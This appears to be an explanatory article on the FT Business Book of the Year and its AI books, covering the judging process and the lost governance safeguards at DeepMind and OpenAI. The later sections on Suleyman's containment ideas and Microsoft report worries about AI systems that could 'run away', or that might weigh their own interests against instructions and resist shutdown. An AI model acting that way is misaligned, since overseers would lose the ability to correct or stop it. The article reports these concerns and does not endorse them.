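# The Financial Times Business Book of the Year Award and its books on artificial intelligence

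## How the prize chooses a book, and which AI books it has honoured

The *Financial Times* (FT), a London newspaper, has given its Business Book of the Year Award every year since 2005. The award's stated aim is to find the book with the "most compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues". The winner receives £30,000 and each of the five other finalists £10,000. The prize covers business broadly, including economics, finance, management, history and biography. Three novels have reached the longlist, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Business Book of the Year Longlist Revealed*.

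The three most recent winning books are about artificial intelligence (AI). Parmy Olson won in 2024 with *Supremacy*, Stephen Witt in 2025 with *The Thinking Machine*, and Sebastian Mallaby on 2 December 2026 with *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby, who also won in 2016 with a biography of the central banker Alan Greenspan, is the first author to win twice, according to Talking Biz News' *Mallaby becomes first two-time winner of FT Business Book of the Year*.

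Andrew Hill, the FT journalist who has organised the prize since its launch, sees it as an extension of what the newspaper already does. He told the strategy podcaster Kaihan Krippendorff that publishers bring out about 10,000 business books a year and that busy people need someone to filter them. So when a book about AI wins, the FT is in effect recommending it to executives and investors who want to read about the subject.

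The prize's name has changed with its sponsors. The bank Goldman Sachs backed it from 2005 to 2013 and the consultancy McKinsey from 2014 to 2021. The FT ran it under its own name in 2022. Schroders, a British asset manager, was the partner from 2023 to 2025, and the bank Standard Chartered took over in 2026. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* won in 2024, when the prize was run with Schroders, so it is not a "Financial Times and McKinsey" winner. Modern Diplomacy's *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* (2024) reproduces the release in which the FT and Schroders announced the win.

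### From several hundred entries to one winner

Hill and colleagues look out for forthcoming books that are creating a buzz, have a notable author or just look quirky. They also encourage publishers to enter books they might not have considered contenders. Many entries arrive as PDFs before the books are published.

Hill told Krippendorff that there are around 600 entries in a typical year. A team of FT journalists cuts these to about a hundred. The next cut is harder, and a small group debates which 15 or 16 books to put on the longlist, which the FT publishes in August. A panel of judges led by the FT's editor then chooses a shortlist of six, normally in September (in 2026 it came on 6 October). The judges meet again to pick the winner, which the FT announces in early December.

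Reports of the number of entries vary. Hill gave a figure of more than 500 in both 2023 and 2025. For 2024, the year *Supremacy* won, Roush (2024) reported more than 600 in *FT and Schroders name long list for Business Book of the Year*, the bookselling site LoveReading (2024) reported over 640, and the sponsor, Schroders (2025), later reported over 700. On any of these figures, about one entry in forty reached the longlist. FT journalists therefore eliminate nearly all the entries, and the judges choose from the few that remain.

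A book can bypass the journalists only if the judges call it in themselves and put it straight on the shortlist, as they did in 2023 with Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk*, which had come out only the week before and was not on the longlist. Tertulia's *Financial Times Business Book of the Year Award 2023* (2023) quotes Hill calling this a "rarely-used right". Hill told Roell (2023), in *The Best Business Books of 2023*, that he could remember only one earlier case and wanted it to stay as rare as once a decade, because books ought to go through the longlist. The judges gave the 2023 prize to Amy Edmondson's *Right Kind of Wrong*, a book about learning from failure, rather than to Isaacson's.

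Who are the judges? The FT named its 2024 panel in an announcement that Modern Diplomacy's *The Shortlist for the 2024 Business Book of the Year Award* (2024) carries in full. Roula Khalaf, the FT's editor, was in the chair. With her sat:

- Peter Harrison, chief executive of the sponsor, Schroders
- Daisuke Arakawa, a managing director of Nikkei, the Japanese company that owns the FT
- Mitchell Baker, executive chair of the board of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox web browser
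- Mohamed El-Erian, president of Queens' College, Cambridge, and the winner of the prize in 2008
- Randall Kroszner, an economist at the University of Chicago
- Shriti Vadera, chair of the insurer Prudential and of the Royal Shakespeare Company
- Sherry Coutu, an entrepreneur and angel investor
- Mimi Alemayehou, founder of the firm Semai Ventures
- James Kondo, chairman of the International House of Japan

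The announcement mentions eight judges but lists these nine as well as Khalaf. Hill, who has no vote, counts ten in all. Three of the ten seats belonged to the newspaper, its owner and its sponsor. Nobody on the panel was an AI researcher, and Baker was the only executive of a technology company. The judges run, fund or study businesses, which is sensible for a business prize, but they had no special means of checking technical claims about AI. The 2025 panel had eleven judges, according to All About Book Publishing's *Shortlist for the 2025 Business Book of the Year Award announced* (2025).

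### The criteria, and the trouble with AI books

Hill treats "compelling" and "enjoyable", the two adjectives in the prize's aim, as separate requirements. He told Krippendorff that "compelling" alone could produce a lot of weighty and rather dull contenders. "Enjoyable" is meant to prevent that, because a book that a reader gives up halfway through probably isn't the most enjoyable on the list. The second requirement seems to favour stories. Hill has noticed over the years that management books seldom get far, and he suspects that the judges don't warm to books written as tools for the reader to use. The AI winners since 2024 all follow the founders of companies. A careful technical book on AI safety would probably struggle under these criteria, although the 2015 winner, discussed below, was an argument rather than a story.

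The FT later added a third requirement, the only real change since the beginning: the winner should still be worth reading years later. Hill admits that this is slightly contentious, since nobody can tell when judging, but thinks that past winners have held up pretty well.

AI makes this test much harder to apply because books take a long time to write and print, and the technology keeps changing in the meantime. In 2024 Hill told Roell (2024), in *The Best Business Books of 2024*, that the big question for those filtering the entries was how far an AI book could stand the test of time at all. A year later Hill told Roell (2025), in *The Best Business Books of 2025*, that this question was coming up in the judging more often for AI books than it had for almost any other topic, because the subject changes fast and books on it risk going out of date quickly.

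A related problem is that a book about someone in mid-career has to end before the career does. Hill raised this about the Musk biography, which was the second biography of him to make one of the prize's lists. The problem also applies to the three recent winners, whose main characters are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Hill compares the present to the years when publishers were producing book after book about the financial crisis. The judges had to ask whether anyone had yet written the definitive account. If they honoured a book early, good later books were at a disadvantage because the topic had already won. The prize's record fits this description. Raghuram Rajan's *Fault Lines* won in 2010, beating Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* and Andrew Ross Sorkin's *Too Big to Fail*. Further books on the crisis and its aftermath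 reached the shortlist in 2013 and 2014, including Neil Irwin's *The Alchemists* and Atif Mian and Amir Sufi's *House of Debt*, but none won.

So far, though, the judges have kept honouring books on AI. They honoured *The Thinking Machine* after *Supremacy*, and then *The Infinity Machine*, even though Olson and Mallaby both write at length about Hassabis. Perhaps the judges consider AI too large for one definitive book, or perhaps the entries on other subjects were weaker, but the published record doesn't show which.

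The journalists try to keep AI books from filling the longlist. By Hill's rough count, about half of the 16 books on the 2025 longlist had some link to technology, and AI was still a dominant theme. Part of the challenge was to make sure the list was not entirely about technology. Hill had earlier told Krippendorff that nobody wants 15 books on one subject. An AI book therefore competes partly against other AI books for a limited number of places, and a good one can miss out because the journalists already have enough books on the subject.

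### The finalists on AI

The table lists the finalists that deal with AI or with automation and military technology close to it, together with one borderline case.

| Year | Book | Author | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *The Second Machine Age* | Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee | Digital technology, work and prosperity | Finalist |
| 2015 | *The Rise of the Robots* | Martin Ford | Automation and unemployment | **Winner** |
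| 2020 | *A World Without Work* | Daniel Susskind | Automation and how to respond to it | Finalist |
| 2022 | *Chip War* (borderline) | Chris Miller | Semiconductors | **Winner** |
| 2023 | *The Coming Wave* | Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar | Containing AI and other new technologies | Finalist |
| 2024 | *Supremacy* | Parmy Olson | OpenAI and DeepMind | **Winner** |
| 2024 | *Unit X* | Raj M. Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff | The Pentagon and Silicon Valley | Finalist |
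| 2025 | *The Thinking Machine* | Stephen Witt | Nvidia and Jensen Huang | **Winner** |
| 2026 | *The Infinity Machine* | Sebastian Mallaby | Google DeepMind and Demis Hassabis | **Winner** |
| 2026 | *Project Maven* | Katrina Manson | AI in warfare | Finalist |
| 2026 | *Prophecy* | Carissa Véliz | Prediction, from oracles to AI | Finalist |

*Chip War* is borderline because it is about the computer chip industry and the rivalry between the United States and China over it. Modern AI depends on those chips, but the book belongs as much with other titles on what Hill calls the substance of capitalism, the physical things that a digital economy still needs. A case could also be made for other books, such as the 2025 finalist *How Progress Ends*. Its author, Carl Benedikt Frey, has published a good deal on AI, but the book is about why whole civilisations stall.

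Excluding *Chip War*, three of these books were finalists in the prize's first 18 editions and seven in the four since. The turning point was ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Hill did not expect books on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, among the 2023 entries, because there had been so little time to write them, and was surprised to find a couple on the longlist. By 2026, half the shortlist dealt with the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Sainsbury Library News' *The Financial Times' Business Book of the Year 2026!* (2026).

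The prize favoured technology books before that, and not only those about AI. Before the 2026 award, Roush (2026) noted in *Three previous winners make FT Business Book shortlist* that technology books had won five of the past six editions. The five include Sarah Frier's history of Instagram (2020), Nicole Perlroth's book on cyberweapons (2021) and *Chip War*. Edmondson's win in 2023 was the exception.

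The AI books were about work up to 2020, and since then they have mostly been about companies, their founders and weapons.

*The Rise of the Robots* is the only winner from the earlier group. Ford, a software entrepreneur, thinks that workers who lose their jobs to machines are running out of other work to move to. When machines took jobs on farms and then in factories, people found new and often better ones elsewhere, because earlier machines tended to transform one industry at a time. Information technology spreads through all industries at once, and new industries use it from the start and hire few people. Ford argues that predictable jobs are the most exposed. Software that learns from records of past work can take over parts of radiology, legal research or news writing as well as warehouse work, so a degree is no sure protection. Workers are also customers, so if automation holds down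 their wages, businesses will find fewer buyers for what the machines produce. Ford proposes a guaranteed basic income. A sceptic would question the assumption that machines will absorb old tasks faster than people find new ones, since this had not happened in earlier waves of automation. Ford also discusses superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field, but treats it as more speculative and does not think mass unemployment requires it, only machines that are cheap and good enough.

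### The longlists, and two books missing from the shortlists

A few other books on AI or related subjects got no further than the longlist. *Power and Progress*, by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, was longlisted in 2023. It is a history of technological breakthroughs which concludes that societies have to manage them carefully if everyone is to benefit. The FT grouped it with three other books on the tensions that fast-moving technology causes. Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine*, also longlisted that year, is about the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The Luddites appeared in three of that year's longlisted books.

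Hill counts a couple of AI books on the 2024 longlist, of which only *Supremacy* went further. Tertulia's *Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year 2024* (2024) also lists Dan Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine*, which is about how large organisations make decisions that nobody has to answer for, and is related to the AI books but not strictly one of them. The 2025 longlist included *Enshittification*, Cory Doctorow's book on why online services get worse. For 2026 the FT sorted its 15 titles into business and power, business and innovation, and business and society, and technology was again prominent.

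Two well-known books on the dangers of AI are missing from the 2025 and 2026 shortlists. *Empire of AI*, by the journalist Karen Hao, is a critical history of OpenAI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Both came out in 2025, the second in September, about a week before that year's shortlist. Its late publication did not necessarily rule it out, because the journalists read unpublished books and the judges can call one in.

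The judges may have rejected these two books, which would mean they had them on their longlist and preferred six others. But a book can also miss the shortlist because its publisher never entered it or because the journalists set it aside over the summer, and the FT does not publish its list of entries.

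## Supremacy: how two AI laboratories came to serve Google and Microsoft

Parmy Olson is a technology columnist at Bloomberg who earlier reported for *Forbes* and *The Wall Street Journal*. *Supremacy*, published in September 2024, is about two men who each set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy from London with a doctorate in neuroscience, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and hoped AGI would cure diseases and make great scientific discoveries. Sam Altman, who ran the Silicon Valley start-up programme Y Combinator, co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and hoped AGI would make everybody richer.

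Both men thought that a profit-seeking company should not have sole control of AGI, and both tried to set up legal structures to prevent it. Olson argues that they failed because they needed money. Building AGI takes huge amounts of computing power and some of the world's most expensive researchers. Only the largest technology companies could pay for these, and they wanted products in return. So DeepMind became part of Google, and OpenAI partnered with Microsoft. Olson told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that "this is really a story about control", and that she would have called the book *Governance* if anybody bought books with that title.

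Olson doesn't think either founder was a fraud. On the podcast Keen On America in November 2024, she described them as people caught in a system where the pull of the big companies was too strong.

The safeguards that the founders planned and then lost make a stronger story than the race in the book's subtitle. Publishers Weekly's review of *Supremacy* (2024) notes surprisingly little direct conflict between Hassabis and Altman, apart from a tense dinner in 2020 at which Hassabis accused Altman of helping bad actors by releasing GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

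### The ethics board that met once

In *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of *Supremacy*, Olson (2025) writes that DeepMind was sold because it was short of money. It paid its researchers about $100,000 a year, while Google and Facebook were offering them several times as much. A former member of the team told Olson that if DeepMind hadn't sold, its rivals would have torn it to pieces.

Facebook offered $800 million for DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, suggested that any sale should require a separate board with legal control of any superintelligence DeepMind built, so that the buyer could not steer it in a dangerous direction. Hassabis and the third founder, Shane Legg, opposed this at first, but Suleyman persuaded them. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook refused the condition and the talks collapsed. The founders also turned down Elon Musk, an early investor in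 DeepMind, who offered shares in his car company, Tesla.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $650 million, $150 million less than Facebook had offered, and accepted two conditions. It would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and it would sign an ethics and safety agreement placing any future AGI under an ethics board.

The board held its first meeting about a year later, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Those present included the three founders, Musk, Google's Larry Page and Sundar Pichai, the investor Reid Hoffman and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Soon afterwards Google told the founders that it no longer wanted a board. It cited legal obstacles and conflicts of interest, since Musk was about to back other AI projects. Some members thought these reasons absurd and suspected that Google didn't want to give up a profitable technology.

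Google's concern about Musk was reasonable, since he co-founded a direct competitor before the end of 2015. But his conflict of interest was a reason to replace him, not to abolish the board, so the members' suspicion seems fair. The founders had most of their bargaining power before the sale. Afterwards they could threaten to leave, but leaving would have meant giving up Google's money and computers.

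The fate of the condition on military use is less clear. Google publicly pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the change.

### The attempt to leave Google

Google offered the founders an alternative to the board. It was about to reorganise itself as Alphabet, a holding company whose units would have their own budgets and boards, and executives told the founders that DeepMind could become one of these units. The discussions lasted a year and a half. Some units, such as the life sciences business Verily, became separate companies, but DeepMind did not.

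The founders then designed a new kind of organisation, a "global interest corporation", which Olson compared to a non-governmental organisation or a United Nations body when talking to Hendrix. Former politicians and other eminent people would sit on its board and oversee any AGI. DeepMind approached Barack Obama and Al Gore, among others, and some of those it asked agreed to serve. The founders flew the entire staff to Scotland to announce the plan. Olson reported that Google signed a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal, agreeing to give the new organisation $15 billion over ten years.

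In April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff that the talks were over and its status would not change. Olson, then at *The Wall Street Journal*, broke the story and discussed it in the newspaper's podcast episode *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. She told Keen On America that most of the staff were very disappointed.

Olson links the failure of this safeguard to the loss of an ally. Page had believed in AGI and trusted Hassabis to run DeepMind as he saw fit, but he had stepped down as chief executive. The funding arrangement may also have contributed. An independent DeepMind would still have relied on Google's $15 billion for ten years, and it's not obvious why a company with shareholders would keep paying for something it no longer controlled once it saw AI as central to its business.

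Google took more control of DeepMind in April 2023, when it merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presented the merger as an effort to keep Google from falling behind.

### OpenAI's non-profit

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit organisation in December 2015. He had seen DeepMind's work as an investor and did not want Google to be the only company with AGI. OpenAI would have no shareholders, publish its research and cooperate with other laboratories. In its 2018 charter, it also promised to stop competing and help if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first.

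Donations could not cover OpenAI's costs. Musk left the board in February 2018 after trying to take over the organisation, and much of the money expected from him never came. Meanwhile, Google's wealth helped DeepMind hire. Olson reports in *Book Extract* that Hassabis used to email OpenAI's leaders to remind them that he could outbid them for engineers. OpenAI's managers showed these emails to job candidates as proof that DeepMind was worried.

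In March 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm with new safeguards. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit, whose board kept control of the whole organisation. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The board alone would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology would not cover AGI.

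The cap was generous, since an investor could turn $10 million into $1 billion before reaching it. The new arrangement also did nothing to protect openness. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the details of how it had trained the model, citing competition and safety.

### ChatGPT and five days in November 2023

ChatGPT uses the transformer, a design for language software that Google researchers published in 2017. Google used it mainly to interpret and translate text. According to Olson, OpenAI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford saw that it could also generate text. Google had chatbots of its own but kept them from the public. Olson writes that the company worried people might use a chatbot instead of its search engine, which brings in most of its advertising revenue, and that a chatbot might embarrass it by writing something toxic. People at OpenAI were astonished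 that Google did nothing, and one told Olson that they felt they were playing with Google's toys.

This episode doesn't fit the thesis very well, because Google, an advertising company, held back while OpenAI, a laboratory under a non-profit board, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's caution was itself commercial, and it ended within months of the release. But profit-seeking companies don't always rush, since a company with a comfortable business has reasons to wait until somebody threatens it.

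OpenAI's board used its main power on 17 November 2023 and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had by then committed a reported $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to join him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

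The safeguard worked as intended insofar as a board with no financial stake in the company removed its chief executive. It then failed because the staff could leave and Microsoft owned the computers. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for Olson's thesis, although the employees had their own shares to consider as well as Microsoft's money.

### The dangers that Olson stresses

Olson's first worry is the power of a few companies. *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, her summary of the book, says that the six biggest technology companies were together worth nearly $16 trillion and had taken over promising AI start-ups in the previous two years through deals structured to avoid antitrust rules. She expects them to gain more control over people's data and more influence over public opinion, and to profit most from the jobs that AI replaces.

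Hill, the prize's organiser, told Roell that someone had objected to this, pointing out to him that Google and Microsoft have competitors and that AI start-ups are developing so fast that an oligopoly is less likely. The objection has gained force since then. By August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. But Google and Amazon have both put billions of dollars into Anthropic, so a new competitor does not necessarily mean less dependence on the old giants. More competitors would spread power more widely, but competition also made Google drop its caution, a tension that Olson doesn't resolve.

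Another worry is bias. Olson reports that a popular image generator produced white men when asked for pictures of chief executives and black men when asked for criminals. In 2021 researchers at Google and the University of Washington warned in a paper that large language models could reinforce stereotypes and spread misinformation. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs at Google, although Google maintains that Gebru resigned.

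OpenAI and DeepMind do not disclose their training data, so independent researchers can't examine it for likely harms. Much of the research that might help hold the companies to account also depends on them. According to Olson, 66% of academic papers in 2022 had ties to companies like Google and Microsoft.

Olson considers weak government oversight the biggest problem. She told Hendrix that fines don't work because companies treat them as a cost of doing business, and hoped that courts might break up Google instead. In September 2025 a US judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Olson had also predicted to Keen On America that Musk would persuade Donald Trump to keep some form of safety checks on AI models. Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI in January 2025, and its replacement contained no such checks. By April 2026 Olson sounded more resigned, calling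 multi-billion-dollar fines "a parking ticket for these companies" in the BBC's *Parmy Olson, AI expert* (2026).

Still, Olson thinks AI can be controlled, and she blames governments for not using the powers they have. The FT headlined its interview with her after the award "It's not uncontrollable", and the episode notes of Financial Times' *Business Book of the Year* (2025), in which Hill interviews her, present the importance of oversight as central to the conversation. She had told Hendrix that people design every feature of an app, and that remembering this keeps technology from seeming uncontrollable.

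These dangers matter less if AI turns out to be a fad. In *A new book chronicles the battle over AI, but fails to question*, a *Los Angeles Times* review, Hiltzik (2024) praised Olson's reporting and her portraits of the two men but complained that she took the technology's importance for granted. People have been making overconfident predictions about AI since the 1950s, and Hiltzik thought Olson said too little about this history. He saw no evidence that the machines were intelligent, since they only recombined what people had written, and suggested that the field might fizzle out like the dot-com boom.

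Events since the review have weakened this criticism. A month after it appeared, Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, including many that no scientist had worked out. Axios described the leading models as advancing rapidly in 2026. Olson was right to treat AI as worth fighting over. Hiltzik's complaint about hype is stronger when applied to the companies' promises, and Olson shares some of that scepticism. She told Hendrix that a former member of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had called AGI the "rapture for nerds".

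Andrew Keen, the host of Keen On America, made a different complaint, telling Olson she had left out the ethical questions. Olson disagreed completely. The middle of the book covers research on AI ethics, and she called the last quarter almost a polemic.

### Olson on extinction

Hiltzik and Olson both call existential risk a distraction. The term refers to the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Olson writes in the prologue that such science-fiction scenarios draw attention away from more insidious threats, such as racism and the collapse of creative industries.

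Olson's argument is mostly about who holds these beliefs and what effects they have. Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy Estonian who was one of DeepMind's first investors, came to fear AI after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on it, and pressed it to hire people to work on safety. Musk got his fears from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that turns everything into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible. Olson thinks predictions of doom made AI more attractive to business by making it sound enormously powerful. She thinks they also gave people like Altman, who believed that only they could build AGI safely, a reason to hurry.

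Olson also objects to how funding is divided. In *Supremacy*, a netwars review of the book, Wendy Grossman highlights Olson's point that researchers who study present harms, such as bias and the exploitation of workers, have 1% or less of the funding available to those working on the safety of superintelligence.

The history of OpenAI supports the point about hurrying, but the idea's rich backers and convenient effects have no bearing on whether the risk is real. When scientists said that AI was only mathematics, Tallinn answered that a tiger is only a set of biochemical reactions and can still do a great deal of damage. Olson quotes this but doesn't really reply to it. It also isn't clear that worry about extinction crowds out worry about bias. The European Union's AI Act, the most important AI law of the period, covers bias and factual errors, as Olson told Hendrix.

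The safeguards whose loss Olson regrets came largely from people who were afraid of AGI. Legg told her that DeepMind's founders wanted enough independence to act if a very powerful AGI became a threat. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI to keep AGI out of Google's sole control, is by Olson's account truly worried about existential risk. A board that could overrule Google would have helped against both kinds of danger, and its failure should worry people on either side of the argument.

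### What has happened since

OpenAI has gone further in the direction Olson described. It first planned to free its business from the non-profit's control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the directors and received a stake of about 26%, while Microsoft held about 27%. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models now ran until 2032 and included models built after AGI, which the 2019 terms had excluded.

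So most of OpenAI's original safeguards are gone. The foundation still controls the board, but the events of November 2023 showed how little that control can matter in practice. Olson's 2024 claim that Microsoft was gaining control of OpenAI now looks too strong, though. The same deal ended Microsoft's right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI has raised money from many other investors. It answers to investors in general more than to any one company, and has become one of the powerful technology companies that its founders worried about.

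Google DeepMind fits the thesis more closely. Olson had heard from former executives that Hassabis might become the next chief executive of Google. Instead, in August 2026, he gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, who told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". Axios also reported that employees were pushing back, morale was low and a flagship model was months late.

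Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, also a public benefit corporation. Dean said the new company might make decisions not purely in its financial interest, which would be harder at a public company like Google. Google is investing in it and will supply its computing power.

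## The Coming Wave, The Thinking Machine and The Infinity Machine

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind founder who pressed for the ethics board, left Google in 2022 and co-founded another AI start-up, Inflection AI. A year later he published *The Coming Wave*, written with the British author Michael Bhaskar. While Olson's book is about who should control an AI laboratory, Suleyman asks whether anybody can control technologies like AI. He answers, roughly, that we probably can't but have to.

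### The Coming Wave

Suleyman calls this control containment, the power to limit a technology or, if necessary, shut it down. It has seldom worked. Useful inventions get cheaper and spread, and their inventors soon lose control over how people use them. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (Rowe, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Suleyman remarks that the bomb's designers had no more power to prevent nuclear war than Henry Ford had to prevent car crashes. Still, he considers nuclear weapons the closest containment has come to success. Few countries have them, partly because they are so expensive and difficult to build.

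AI and synthetic biology, the design and building of DNA, don't have that advantage. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Coming Wave* says Suleyman distinguishes the new technologies by four features. They let a small group do enormous harm. They improve faster than lawmakers can respond. They have many uses, so a tool for finding medicines can also find poisons. AI can also increasingly act without a person directing it. Suleyman points out that a machine for printing DNA fits on a bench and can cost as little as $25,000. Countries want to beat their rivals, companies want profits and scientists want to publish first, so no one has much reason to stop.

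This leads to the book's central dilemma. If the tools spread freely, somebody will eventually use them to cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. But to rule this out, a government would have to watch almost everybody. The Apple Books page for *The Coming Wave* describes the choice as one between "unprecedented harms" and "overbearing surveillance". Suleyman doesn't think societies can give up on new technology either, because they are ageing and their climate is changing, and they need it to cope. He called the first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and the second-to-last "Containment Must Be Possible".

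The last chapter sets out ten steps, which Suleyman asks readers to picture as circles around the technology, with engineers in the innermost circle and the general public in the outermost. Three of the inner steps are the most concrete:

- **Technical safety.** Suleyman wants a research programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, and suggests that the law should make leading companies spend at least 20% of their research budgets on safety.
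- **Audits.** Outsiders would test AI systems and companies would report their failures. In biology, DNA printers would check each order against a list of dangerous sequences before making it.
- **Choke points.** Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. Governments can slow everybody down by restricting sales at any of these points, which would buy time for the other steps.

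The outer steps include taxes, licences, treaties and popular movements.

A reviewer for Air University, which educates US Air Force officers, called most of the steps grandiose and largely unattainable because of the cost and bureaucracy. Mitcham and Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology, found the policy proposals the most problematic part of the book. Suleyman admits that the programme is close to impossible. He argues that the steps are layers, so each can fail some of the time, and that even a delay is useful if people use it to prepare vaccines or better security.

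It is harder to say whether containment can work without the controls that Suleyman fears. If one person with a cheap machine can start a pandemic, somebody has to know who owns the machines and what they are making. Suleyman's steps mostly avoid this by monitoring a few suppliers rather than the whole population. That seems right, though limited, because a DNA printer can block attempts to make smallpox without much information about its owner.

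It works much less well for software that people can copy. Sebastian Mallaby, whose own book comes next, told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that hackers used Anthropic's AI, Claude, and to a lesser extent ChatGPT to steal electoral records in Mexico. The companies could cut the hackers off because the models ran on servers they controlled. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. To contain such a model after its release, a government would have to inspect private computers, which is the surveillance Suleyman wants to avoid. So his approach depends heavily on stopping the most dangerous models from getting out.

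Suleyman also had a stake in the industry. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion a few months before the book came out, and a rich company can bear licences and audits more easily than a newcomer can. A book about how powerful AI will be is also good advertising for someone who sells it. But he had argued for outside control of DeepMind long before he had a book to sell, and a compulsory 20% for safety would have cost his own company a lot. The fairest test of his motives is probably what he did when he had more power.

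### Suleyman at Microsoft

Microsoft hired Suleyman in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI at the time barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. Once a new contract removed these limits, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team in November 2025.

He calls its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. He thinks the question of what kind of AI the world wants is probably the most important of our time (Suleyman, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, 2025). He told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission", and that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability (*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, 2025). In an interview a month later, he promised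 to stop work on any system that might "run away from us" (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025).

This is containment applied to one company, but the promise leaves Microsoft to judge its own systems, whereas the book called for outside auditors. It's also hard to tell whether Microsoft trails its rivals out of caution or because it started late. At a conference in December 2026, Suleyman said that safety, alignment and containment were "the only thing that matters", and that Microsoft deliberately stayed two or three months behind the most advanced models because being at the front costs so much. *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports his forecast that AI will beat people at many or most office tasks by 2028 at the latest. If that's right, a three-month gap offers little protection, because Microsoft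 would have each dangerous ability almost as soon as its rivals did.

Suleyman also campaigns against treating AI as if it might be conscious. In a September 2026 essay, he criticised Anthropic for training Claude to think that it may be conscious and may deserve some independence. He argues that an AI that believes its rights are under attack could become impossible to control. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, points out that Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic, and that Suleyman said in June that he wanted to "eliminate" what Microsoft pays for its models.

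His argument about control is stronger than his argument about suffering. He says that only something with a biological pain network can suffer, but this is more a definition than a finding, and researchers who are unsure about AI consciousness won't accept it. The argument about control doesn't depend on that claim, because a model that has learned to weigh its own interests against its instructions could be harder to shut down whether or not it feels anything. Anthropic has taken only modest practical steps so far, such as letting some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users in what the company describes as rare and extreme cases.

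### The Infinity Machine

Mallaby is a former contributing editor of the FT and now a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He asked Hassabis for access in November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The two talked for more than thirty hours, according to the council's *Sebastian Mallaby Wins the Financial Times Business Book of the Year*. Mallaby also interviewed over a hundred other people, including Suleyman. The book's title refers to problems with an almost infinite number of possible answers, such as choosing a move in the board game Go or working out how a protein folds. DeepMind became famous for building systems that could find good answers without trying every possible one.

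Hassabis has taken the dangers of AI seriously from the start. He and Shane Legg got to know each other at a lecture on AI safety. To avoid disaster, he originally wanted a single project in which the best scientists would gather somewhere secluded, as the physicists of the Manhattan Project did, and build superintelligence carefully, without competitors. OpenAI's founding in 2015 ended that hope. Hassabis has since proposed an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, to oversee the last steps to AGI. At Davos in 2025 he warned that systems that act on their own would be "far more risky".

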